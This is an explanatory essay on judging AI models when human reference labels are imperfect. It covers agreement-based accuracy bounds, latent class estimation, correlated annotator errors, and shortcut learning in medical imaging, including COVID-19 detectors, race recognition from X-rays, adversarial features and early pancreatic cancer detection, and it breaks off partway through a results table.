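A model may score as well as people do against imperfect labels and still be much worse at the task. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored three radiologists and several general-purpose AI models on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority label of five other radiologists as the reference. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the five were unanimous on 345 X-rays, where the three radiologists had an average F1 score of 0.98 and Gemini 3 had 0.76. On the 50 X-rays where the five had split three to two, the three radiologists averaged 0.72 and Gemini 3 had 0.75.

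When experts split three to two, another expert with the same habits will match the majority only about 60% of the time, so these cases do little to distinguish a specialist from a weak model. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement among the experts. However, this can leave some comparisons resting on very few patients. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the radiologists scored 0.68 overall and Gemini 3 scored 0.66. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35, but only 6 of those 162 X-rays were positive.

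Elangovan and colleagues also think it unsurprising that models beat annotators in the simulations by Richie and colleagues, because chance alone can move scores by that much when agreement is low. That can happen on a single test set, but it doesn't explain the simulated result, which was an average over 100 test sets. The 60% figure also doesn't limit what a model can score, because a model that has learned which answer most experts give can match the majority far more often than a typical expert does.

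### Certifying that a model beats the average person

The calculations so far have assumed known accuracies. Xu and colleagues instead asked what can be proved from agreement scores when nobody knows the true labels. They derived an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

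The upper bound on annotators' accuracy assumes that annotators are positively correlated, meaning that one is at least as likely to be right on the cases another gets right as on cases in general. This is plausible because some cases are easy for everybody. If each annotator has accuracy h, two annotators are then both right in at least h² of cases. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement is at least h², and h is at most the square root of their agreement. For the people in the earlier example, the bound is √0.745 = 0.863, slightly above their actual accuracy of 0.85 because it treats every agreement as correct.

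If annotators differ in accuracy, this simple version is only approximate. Suppose one annotator is always right and another guesses. They agree half the time, and √0.5 = 0.71, but their average accuracy is 0.75. The exact bound for K annotators avoids this by including each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves:

upper bound = √( (1/K²) × the sum of agreement over all K² ordered pairs )

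Five annotators make 25 such pairs, and 5 of those pair an annotator with themselves. The exact bound in the example is therefore √((5 + 20 × 0.745) / 25) = 0.892. The two versions converge as the number of annotators grows.

The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the human labels. This agreement includes cases where the model repeats a human mistake. The theorem assumes that when a human label is wrong, the model gives the correct answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Its correct disagreements then at least make up for the mistakes it repeats, so its agreement cannot be higher than its accuracy. With two possible labels, the assumption means the model is right on at least half of the cases that people get wrong.

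The good model from the earlier example agrees with one person on 81.5% of cases, which is below the 86.3% needed to certify it. Even a perfect model would agree with that person on only 85% of cases, so it could never be certified by its agreement with a single annotator.

Pooling the labels solves this problem. If the annotators' errors are independent, the majority of five such annotators is right in 97.3% of cases, and the model agrees with that majority in 0.973 × 0.95 + 0.027 × 0.05 = 92.6% of cases, which is higher than both versions of the human bound. With three annotators, the model would agree with the majority in 89.5% of cases, enough to exceed the approximate bound of 86.3% but not the exact one, which rises to 91.1%.

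Agreement measured on a limited number of cases is also uncertain, so Xu and colleagues calculate a minimum level of confidence in the result:

confidence = 1 − exp(−2N·t_u²) − exp(−2N·t_l²)

N is the number of cases, and t_u and t_l are the margins the user allows for sampling error in the human and model figures, respectively. The margins must be small enough that, after adding t_u under the square root in the human bound and subtracting t_l from the model's figure, the model's figure is still at least as high as the bound. With the approximate bound, the worked example gives about 92% confidence from 1,000 cases, but at most about 5% from 200.

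Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on judging the sentiment of a sentence and on deciding whether one sentence implies another. The best models in their comparison date from around 2020.

| Task | Annotators per item | Human bound, approximate | Human bound, exact | Best model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 3 | 0.939 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 62% |
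| Sentiment, five classes | 3 | 0.660 | 0.790 | 0.591 | not certified |
| Inference | 5 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.919 | 99.99% |

The inference result is much more certain mainly because that test had 10,000 items, compared with 1,821 for two-class sentiment. The confidence figures use the approximate human bound and account only for sampling error, not for the chance that an assumption is false.

To check the assumptions, the researchers made 100 pictures of scattered shapes with known answers and asked ten people to name the most common colour and shape. Both assumptions held. People named the right shape 54% of the time overall, and 59% of the time on pictures where another annotator had got it right. When people's labels were wrong about the shape, the better of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 58%.

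However, the researchers had trained these models on computer-generated pictures with known contents, so the models could not have learned human mistakes. The language models had learned from human labels, so the second assumption is much less secure for them. Nobody could test it because the language tasks had no independent true labels. If sentiment is a matter of judgement, the certificate means only that the model predicts the shared reading better than a single annotator does.

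A certificate also doesn't show how the model compares with the best annotator or with people working as a group. In the worked example, the certified model is right 95% of the time, while the majority vote of the five people used to certify it is right 97.3% of the time.

### Estimating accuracy without the true labels

Statisticians have also tried to estimate accuracies, not just bounds on them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when several observers have recorded the same facts about patients and nobody knows the right answers. These methods are called latent class models because each case belongs to a class (ill or healthy, for example) that nobody observes.

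The procedure goes back and forth between two steps. It can start by treating the majority label as provisionally true and counting how often each observer departs from it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each true label is in each case, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. The new probabilities lead to new error rates, and the steps repeat until the numbers settle. For each case, the second step is:

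probability of class k ∝ base rate of k × the product, over observers, of the probability that each gives the label they gave if k is true

This calculation can show that the majority is probably wrong. Suppose half the patients are ill, one reader is right 95% of the time, and two others are each right 70% of the time. If the best reader calls a patient ill and the other two disagree, the odds of illness are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² = 3.5 to 1, so the patient is probably ill. In principle, the same calculation could show that a model is probably right when it disagrees with most of the human readers.

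It may seem odd that anyone can learn accuracy from agreement alone, but the formula at the start of this section shows how. If each observer is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, the formula rearranges to:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2h − 1)(2m − 1)

When half the cases are positive, the left side is Cohen's kappa. Three observers provide three such equations, one for each pair, with three unknown accuracies. For observers A, B and C, writing K for the left side of each equation, the solution is:

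(2 × accuracy of A − 1)² = K(A,B) × K(A,C) / K(B,C)

In the earlier example, the two people agree with each other on 74.5% of cases, so their K is 0.49. Each agrees with the good model on 81.5%, which gives a K of 0.63. For the model, the right side is 0.63 × 0.63 / 0.49 = 0.81. The square root is 0.9, so the model's accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 85% for each person. Both answers are correct, even though the calculation uses no true labels.

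In general, each observer has a separate sensitivity and specificity, so two observers give five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the base rate. The frequencies of their four possible label combinations provide only three independent numbers. With three observers, there are seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers on these grounds and illustrates the argument with patients whom three radiologists assessed independently.

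Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate error rates with only two tests. If each test's error rates are the same in two populations with different base rates, there are six unknowns (four error rates and two base rates) and six numbers to estimate them from, three from each population. They applied this to the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In a separate group of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

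Their data also show that treating the older test as the truth would have been misleading. In the school district, 18 people tested positive on the older Mantoux test, and only 14 of them were positive on the newer Tine test. Scored against the Mantoux test, the Tine test would have a sensitivity of 78%, but the estimated figure is about 97%. The difference comes from a few false positives on the Mantoux test, which have a large effect when only about 15 people are ill. Hui and Walter noted that evaluations of computer diagnosis had the same problem when researchers took a physician's diagnosis as correct.

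The same numbers always fit a second solution, in which the labels "ill" and "healthy" are swapped and each test is wrong wherever it was right before. Users have to rule it out by assuming that at least one test is better than chance, which is easy to accept for most tests and most doctors. The assumption that errors are independent is harder to justify.

### Why the errors have to be independent

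Observers might agree more often than chance predicts because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. Latent class models of this basic kind exclude the second explanation by assuming that errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once a patient's true state is fixed, one observer's label carries no information about another's. All agreement beyond chance then counts as evidence of accuracy.

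Suppose the two people in the example with the good model now make exactly the same mistakes as each other. Each is still right 85% of the time and still agrees with the model on 81.5% of cases. But they agree with each other on every case, so the formula estimates that both are 100% accurate and the model is 81.5% accurate, wrongly ranking them above it. The same reversal happens even if only some of their mistakes overlap. Once the correlation between their errors passes about 0.27, they agree with each other more often than with the model, and the formula ranks them above it.

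Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example doesn't fit this well, since both tests were skin tests and a person might react to both for a reason other than tuberculosis. The culture results supported their estimates of missed cases but didn't check their estimates of false alarms.

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to catch and miss the same ill patients, in 504 combinations of accuracy, base rate, sample size and correlation. A statistical model that assumed conditional independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests, by a median of 9 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 40. It also underestimated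 the base rate and the specificity of the other two tests. When the correlated tests both miss an ill patient, the statistical model tends to classify the patient as healthy, so it counts a correct positive from another test as a false positive. It would likewise underestimate the accuracy of an AI model that finds disease two similarly trained radiologists both miss.

Larger samples didn't help. Across all the simulations, the 95% intervals for the correlated tests contained the true sensitivities only about 18% of the time, and with 5,000 patients only about 5%. The standard checks for correlated errors flagged the correlated pair in only 10% to 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged the two uncorrelated tests in 50% to 65%. The fitted model accounted for the correlated pair's close agreement with high accuracy estimates for both tests, so the mismatch appeared elsewhere. The checks did find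 the right pair in some settings where the uncorrelated tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones.

People now use these methods to combine labels from AI systems, for which independence is especially doubtful. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene procedure to labels that two language models gave to code comments. Two labellers on one dataset are too few to determine the error rates, so the researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting values and built in a preference for treating the models as accurate. The result depends on those choices and on the assumption that the two models did not learn the same misconceptions from similar training data.

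### A mistake that everyone shares

Every method described so far fails when all the annotators make the same mistake. Suppose five radiologists label 1,000 scans, and 100 of the scans show a faint sign of disease that textbooks wrongly describe as harmless. All five call these scans negative. On the other 900, each radiologist is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent.

Two models are each right on 98% of the other 900 scans. The first also recognises the faint sign 98% of the time, while the second, trained on radiologists' labels, calls every scan with that sign negative. The last column applies the three-observer formula to two radiologists and a model.

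| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority of five | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 85.5% | | 95.5% |
| Model that recognises the sign | 98.0% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Model that repeats the mistake | 88.2% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

Agreement and the certification method both rank the two models in the wrong order. The radiologists' exact upper bound is 0.965, so the method certifies the second model as at least 98.1% accurate, ten points above its true accuracy. The radiologists satisfy the method's first assumption, but the second model violates the other because it repeats nearly all of the majority's mistakes. The first model satisfies both assumptions, but its agreement is too low for it to be certified.

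A full latent class model would do no better. Because five radiologists called each of the 100 scans negative, it would estimate that those patients were almost certainly healthy and count the first model's 98 correct alarms as false. Adding a sixth radiologist who learned from the same textbook would move its estimate further from the truth.

Xu and colleagues name collusion among annotators as one way their assumptions could fail, and they advise collecting some true labels wherever possible. Radiologists who learned from the same textbook can make the same mistake without colluding. Only evidence that the annotators didn't use, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis, could expose it. The first model and the majority differ on about 117 scans, and if the hospital followed up those patients, it would find that the model was right in 99 cases. But following up the second model's disagreements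 would reveal almost nothing, because that model agrees with the radiologists on all 100 scans that they misread.

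## Valid signals, shortcuts and artefacts

A hospital can follow up disputed cases and find that a model was right and the radiologists were wrong. The follow-up doesn't show why the model was right, and the reason affects whether it will be right elsewhere. A model may flag a scan because of a faint shadow in the lung, or because the scan came from a machine that the hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients. Either pattern can produce correct answers in that hospital, but doctors could learn about the disease only from the shadow.

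A valid signal is a pattern in the input that helps predict the true label, including in new settings, for reasons connected with the task. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a particular dataset through an association outside the task. An artefact is a pattern left by how people recorded or processed the data, rather than by what they recorded.

A pattern can be both a shortcut and an artefact, or only one of them. The letter a radiographer puts on an X-ray to mark the patient's left side is an artefact. It becomes a shortcut if one hospital has its own style of letter and most of the ill patients. A patient's sex is not an artefact, but a model that relies partly on it to diagnose an infection is using a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a tool for detecting shortcuts, mentions models that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The drain is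 really in the patient's chest, but it is there because a doctor has already found the problem, so a model that relies on drains will miss the patients who still need one.

### Four questions about a pattern

1. Does the pattern predict the label in the data at hand?
2. Does it still predict the label at new sites and on new machines?
3. Does it still predict the label among cases that are alike in other known respects, such as the patient's age or the type of machine?
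4. Does it predict the label for a reason that belongs to the task?

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients at the bedside with a portable machine and another 1,000 in the radiology department with a fixed one. A model has learned only to distinguish the two machines, and it labels every bedside image as pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable machine, all called positive | 600 | 400 | 60% |
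| Fixed machine, all called negative | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Total | 700 | 1,300 | 75% |

The model has a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 69% and an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.77, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would do about as well at any other hospital that keeps its portable machines for the sickest patients. But it gives the same output for everyone X-rayed on the same machine, so within each row its AUC is 0.50.

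The machine used therefore predicts pneumonia, and may still do so elsewhere, but it can't distinguish between patients examined on the same machine. Other patterns fail in different comparisons.

| Pattern | Predicts the label | Persists elsewhere | Survives when known variables are fixed | Right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow cast by a tumour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drain, as a sign of a collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | No, useless among untreated patients | No |
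| Portable machine, as a sign of pneumonia | Yes | Often | No | No |
| One hospital's style of side marker | Yes | No | No | No |

Comparing only similar cases can also hide a valid signal. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 chest X-rays by their projection, the direction the beam travels through the chest. Radiographers usually send the beam from back to front, but often from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand. Yayan points out that projection may therefore reflect both the technique and how ill the patient is. If researchers compare only patients with the same projection, they also remove some of the real difference in illness, and a valid sign of severe disease could look weaker than it is.

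### Beer, beans and knees

Training a model to predict something an image can't plausibly show is one way to test how easily it picks up shortcuts. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes such an experiment by Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback. They trained models to predict whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, using knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. They had more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The models were surprisingly accurate.

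The researchers attribute this to confounding variables, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identify the clinic. If people near one clinic eat more refried beans than people near another, a model that recognises the clinic can guess their diet. A model could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray. Attempts to remove these cues had little success, because a model kept from using one would learn another it had previously ignored. So a pattern that persists when researchers hold the clinic and the machine fixed may still depend on something nobody thought to record.

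Some of the accuracy could have come from the knees themselves. Men's knees are larger on average than women's, and men and women may drink different amounts of beer. Even so, a knee X-ray would not be useful evidence of drinking.

The absurd labels made the problem obvious. If the same models had predicted which patients would need surgery in five years, researchers might have thought the models had found a sign that radiologists had missed. Hill says the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine.

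### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, a plausible label hid the problem when several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they learned. Their first dataset resembled those teams' datasets. The 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources would therefore also separate positive from negative images.

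Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on the second, and networks trained on the second also did much worse on the first. The second dataset had seemed safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, did no better. Some Spanish patients might also have tested positive without visible signs of disease on their X-rays. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

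They then mapped which pixels most influenced the networks' output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted side markers, arrows and the image edges. To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most 4 had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in the positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700.

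The half of the performance that remained at the new hospitals may not have come from valid signals either. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the projection in both datasets, and the positioning of positive and negative patients differed in similar ways in both. If more men than women have COVID-19 at two hospitals, a model that recognises sex will keep some accuracy when moved between them, so success at a new hospital can't establish that a pattern is a valid signal. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is a rough estimate, since a real sign may also be harder to detect on images from unfamiliar machines.

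Researchers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before anyone uses it to train a diagnostic model, although they will find only the shortcuts they think to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this with networks built to respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

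Checking that a model relies on the right part of an image is not enough to rule out a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered different parts of medical images and measured how well models still performed. On chest X-rays, the scores were strong evidence that models were using irrelevant regions. On photographs of the eye, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, but the researchers warned that a model could focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it.

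### Recognising race from X-rays

A pattern that persists across hospitals but that nobody can identify is harder to interpret than a shortcut like a side marker, which is easy to dismiss once someone has found it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from an X-ray.

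On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 for identifying Black patients. When the researchers tested a network on a collection from a different hospital, its AUCs were still 0.96 to 0.98. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients on chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. Measuring agreement with radiologists could not have revealed this ability, because the reference standard had to come from the patients.

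Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks could be relying on known differences between the groups. They trained separate models to predict race from those differences alone.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
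| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of these performed nearly as well as the images. The networks also worked among patients of similar body-mass index (AUC 0.92 to 0.99) and among patients whose X-rays showed no abnormality (0.91 to 0.95). However, networks trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75 on one collection. Disease may therefore carry some of the information, although a smaller balanced training set could also have lowered the score.

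The information about race was spread across the image. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference. The researchers also used a filter that removes broad shapes and keeps fine detail. Networks still recognised race when the filtering was so heavy that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the picture was an X-ray.

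These tests rule out several simple explanations, but they leave open an important one, that images were taken differently for patients of different races. Gichoya and colleagues noted that in two of the collections, all patients were imaged in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". But two patients imaged in the same room can have different projections or exposure settings, and those differences could correlate with race if, for example, one group more often arrives too ill to stand.

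Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical parameters such as the view contributed substantially to the networks' ability to recognise race, according to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). Lotter also found that adjusting for these parameters reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to call ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others.

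*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reduced each of 298,827 chest X-rays to the percentage of its pixels at each shade of grey. Shuffling the pixels wouldn't change these percentages, so they contain no information about anatomical shapes. A model given only the percentages predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. Much of the information about race must therefore be available without any visible structure, but this result doesn't show where it comes from. Exposure settings, image processing and body composition can all affect how bright an X-ray is.

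The view, other technical parameters and some difference in overall brightness therefore explain part of the ability. Body-mass index, breast density and recorded diagnoses explain little on their own. It remains unclear how much of the ability would be left if researchers could hold every technical parameter fixed, and whether the rest comes from the body, unrecorded differences in imaging, or many weak cues together. Gichoya and colleagues allowed that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

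### Does a diagnostic model use race?

A network that can be trained to recognise race may not use race when it diagnoses disease. The concern that networks do so arose partly from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In the one collection that recorded race, the paper's models wrongly labelled ill Black and Hispanic patients as healthy more often than ill White patients. The models also raised fewer false alarms for Black and Hispanic patients, so they were not making more mistakes of every kind for these groups.

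We would expect that pattern if a model had learned that a group was ill less often in its training data. The pattern could also come from the labels, which software had extracted from clinical records. If doctors had missed disease more often in some groups, the labels would contain the same bias. Sutariya and Petersen cite later work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that the racial differences tended to disappear after they controlled for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

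Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease on MIMIC-CXR, then kept its image-processing layers fixed and trained a small classifier to predict race from their output. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to recognise race. Precautions such as using only frontal views may explain part of the difference. They also tried three ways of processing the images: blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, and evening out local contrast. The table gives the results on CheXpert, a dataset from a different hospital.

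| Processing | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Blacking out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it made race harder to predict with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. On new images from MIMIC-CXR itself, however, none of the methods changed the race score by more than 0.01. Blacking out lowered the race score most but did not narrow the gap in diagnosis (last column), while adjusting the contrast narrowed the gap slightly without affecting the race score. A network's race score is therefore a poor measure of how unequally it diagnoses patients.

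Glocker and colleagues found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease carried about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs. Training on photographs does not reward a network for learning about race in X-rays, so this suggests that the diagnostic networks used race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. But MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* notes that diagnostic models can also predict sex and age very well, and these are often much more closely related to disease than race is.

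If a diagnostic model used race, its average accuracy could rise in a hospital where some groups were ill more often. Using race would still be a shortcut, because the model would be raising or lowering its estimate for a patient without any evidence from that patient's lungs. The networks trained by Gichoya and colleagues found real information that experts had missed, but it was information about race rather than disease.

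### Are patterns that people can't see real features?

Most researchers once considered a network's reliance on patterns people can't see a defect. Their main evidence was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. One common explanation was that networks had memorised random quirks of their training images.

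Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were responding to patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

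average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker could make to each image:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the shape of an animal's ears scores 0.8 on the first measure and a faint texture scores 0.3, and an attacker can lower either score by 0.5. Ear shape would still score 0.3 after the attack, but the texture would score −0.2 and predict the wrong animal. The texture is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

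To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and chose a new class for each one at random. They altered each photograph slightly until an existing network assigned it to the new class, then changed its label to match. To a person, the whole training set seemed mislabelled, since a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog.

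They trained a new network on these images, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. It must have learned what a cat looks like from the tiny alterations, because the visible content had almost no connection with the new labels. The same faint patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns.

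This is strong evidence that the patterns are not random quirks of the training images. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a network than any other feature that predicts equally well. A pattern that people can't see because of the limits of human vision may be just as informative as one they can.

However, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the experiment shows only that the patterns predict labels on new images from that collection. A COVID-19 detector that relied on side markers also did well on new images from its own sources. The result therefore rules out chance, but the patterns could still be shortcuts or artefacts.

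Later replies have mostly argued that there are several kinds of invisible pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that occur together with meaningful ones, such as fine details of a visible shape, from dataset artefacts unrelated to the visible content. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no predictive feature at all and exploit a blind spot of one network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, since they claimed only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

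Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a more direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reasoning that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. They built sets of images containing only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One used labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. The other three had the network match altered copies of the same image, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy reached after training on ordinary images.

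On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, but the non-robust ones kept only 31% under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The result is a reason to be suspicious of these features, but it doesn't prove that they are uninformative. A faint texture does little to help a network fill in missing patches, so a network trained on that task may not learn it, even if the texture is an excellent way to identify the animal. The researchers had also extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may have favoured learning from labels in the comparison.

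### Buckner's theory of artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that artefacts are a third kind of pattern, besides signal and noise, because they can be useful for prediction without being properties of the thing under study. He thinks the debate has suffered from treating every pattern as one of the other two. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to show where the light source is, but it isn't an object in the scene, and its shape and colour depend partly on the lens.

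His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps abruptly to a new level, the sum overshoots that level. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump accurately, but not to judge how high the signal goes.

Buckner allows that some invisible patterns may reflect real properties rather than artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to most people. The contrasts are real and may explain why a mating display works. A network might similarly respond to a real property that people lack the senses or the memory to recognise. Buckner's main example is protein folding, where the network AlphaFold had beaten the best existing methods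 on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that such networks may rely on complex patterns spread across the whole protein chain, much like the invisible patterns in photographs.

Buckner connects this possibility to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue" equally well, yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after that date too. W. V. Quine suggested that people find some categories natural because ancestors whose sense of similarity led to good predictions were more likely to survive and reproduce. But those ancestors did not need to predict how proteins fold. In such fields, Buckner argues, a network's unfamiliar categories could be the better starting point.

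To tell real properties from artefacts, he proposes that researchers first classify the patterns and find out what produces each kind. Early image generators, for example, often produced a faint checkerboard, which researchers traced to one processing step and learned to reduce. He also recommends looking for the same pattern with very different methods, since an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. Li and colleagues later ran a similar test, and the non-robust features did badly. By contrast, networks of several designs have recognised race from several types of scan, but they could all have been using the same differences in how hospitals take images.

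Buckner's last proposal is to intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes. Whenever he cycled through a certain forest in bright sun, he used to get a migraine that began with a jagged shape in his vision. The shape perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but removing it with a drug would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if researchers could use a network's patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the patterns were real.

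This test is too strict for many medical signs, and Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to manage without it. A cream that hides a measles rash doesn't cure measles, but the rash is still a valid sign because the disease causes it. A better test for a pattern in a scan is whether it changes when the disease does. A tumour's shadow should disappear after a surgeon removes the tumour, but a hospital's side marker will look the same on the next X-ray whether or not the patient has recovered.

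## Medical images: signals that radiologists missed

When a radiologist clears a scan and a model flags it, the patient's later history can often show which was right. Researchers take old scans that radiologists read as normal, find out which patients later developed cancer, and check which scans the model flags.

### Cancer in a normal-looking pancreas

In more than 85% of patients, pancreatic cancer has already spread by the time of diagnosis, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026). Some of these patients had an abdominal CT scan for another reason in the years before diagnosis. Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues built a model to find the disease on such scans, the Radiomics-based Early Detection Model (REDMOD), and published their study in *Gut* in April 2026.

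BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, reports that the team collected scans from 219 people who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer between three months and about three years later. Radiologists had seen no sign of the disease on any of these scans. The controls were 1,243 people who still had no pancreatic cancer three years after their scans.

The team trained REDMOD on 969 scans and tested it on the other 493. The test set had 63 scans from people later diagnosed with the cancer and 430 from controls, according to HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026). Two abdominal radiologists also read scans from the study without knowing who was later diagnosed. REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 future cancers, and the median time from scan to diagnosis was 475 days. The specificities below come from Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer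 up to 3 years earlier*. The last two rows apply each reader's rates to the test set's mix of future patients and controls.

| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |
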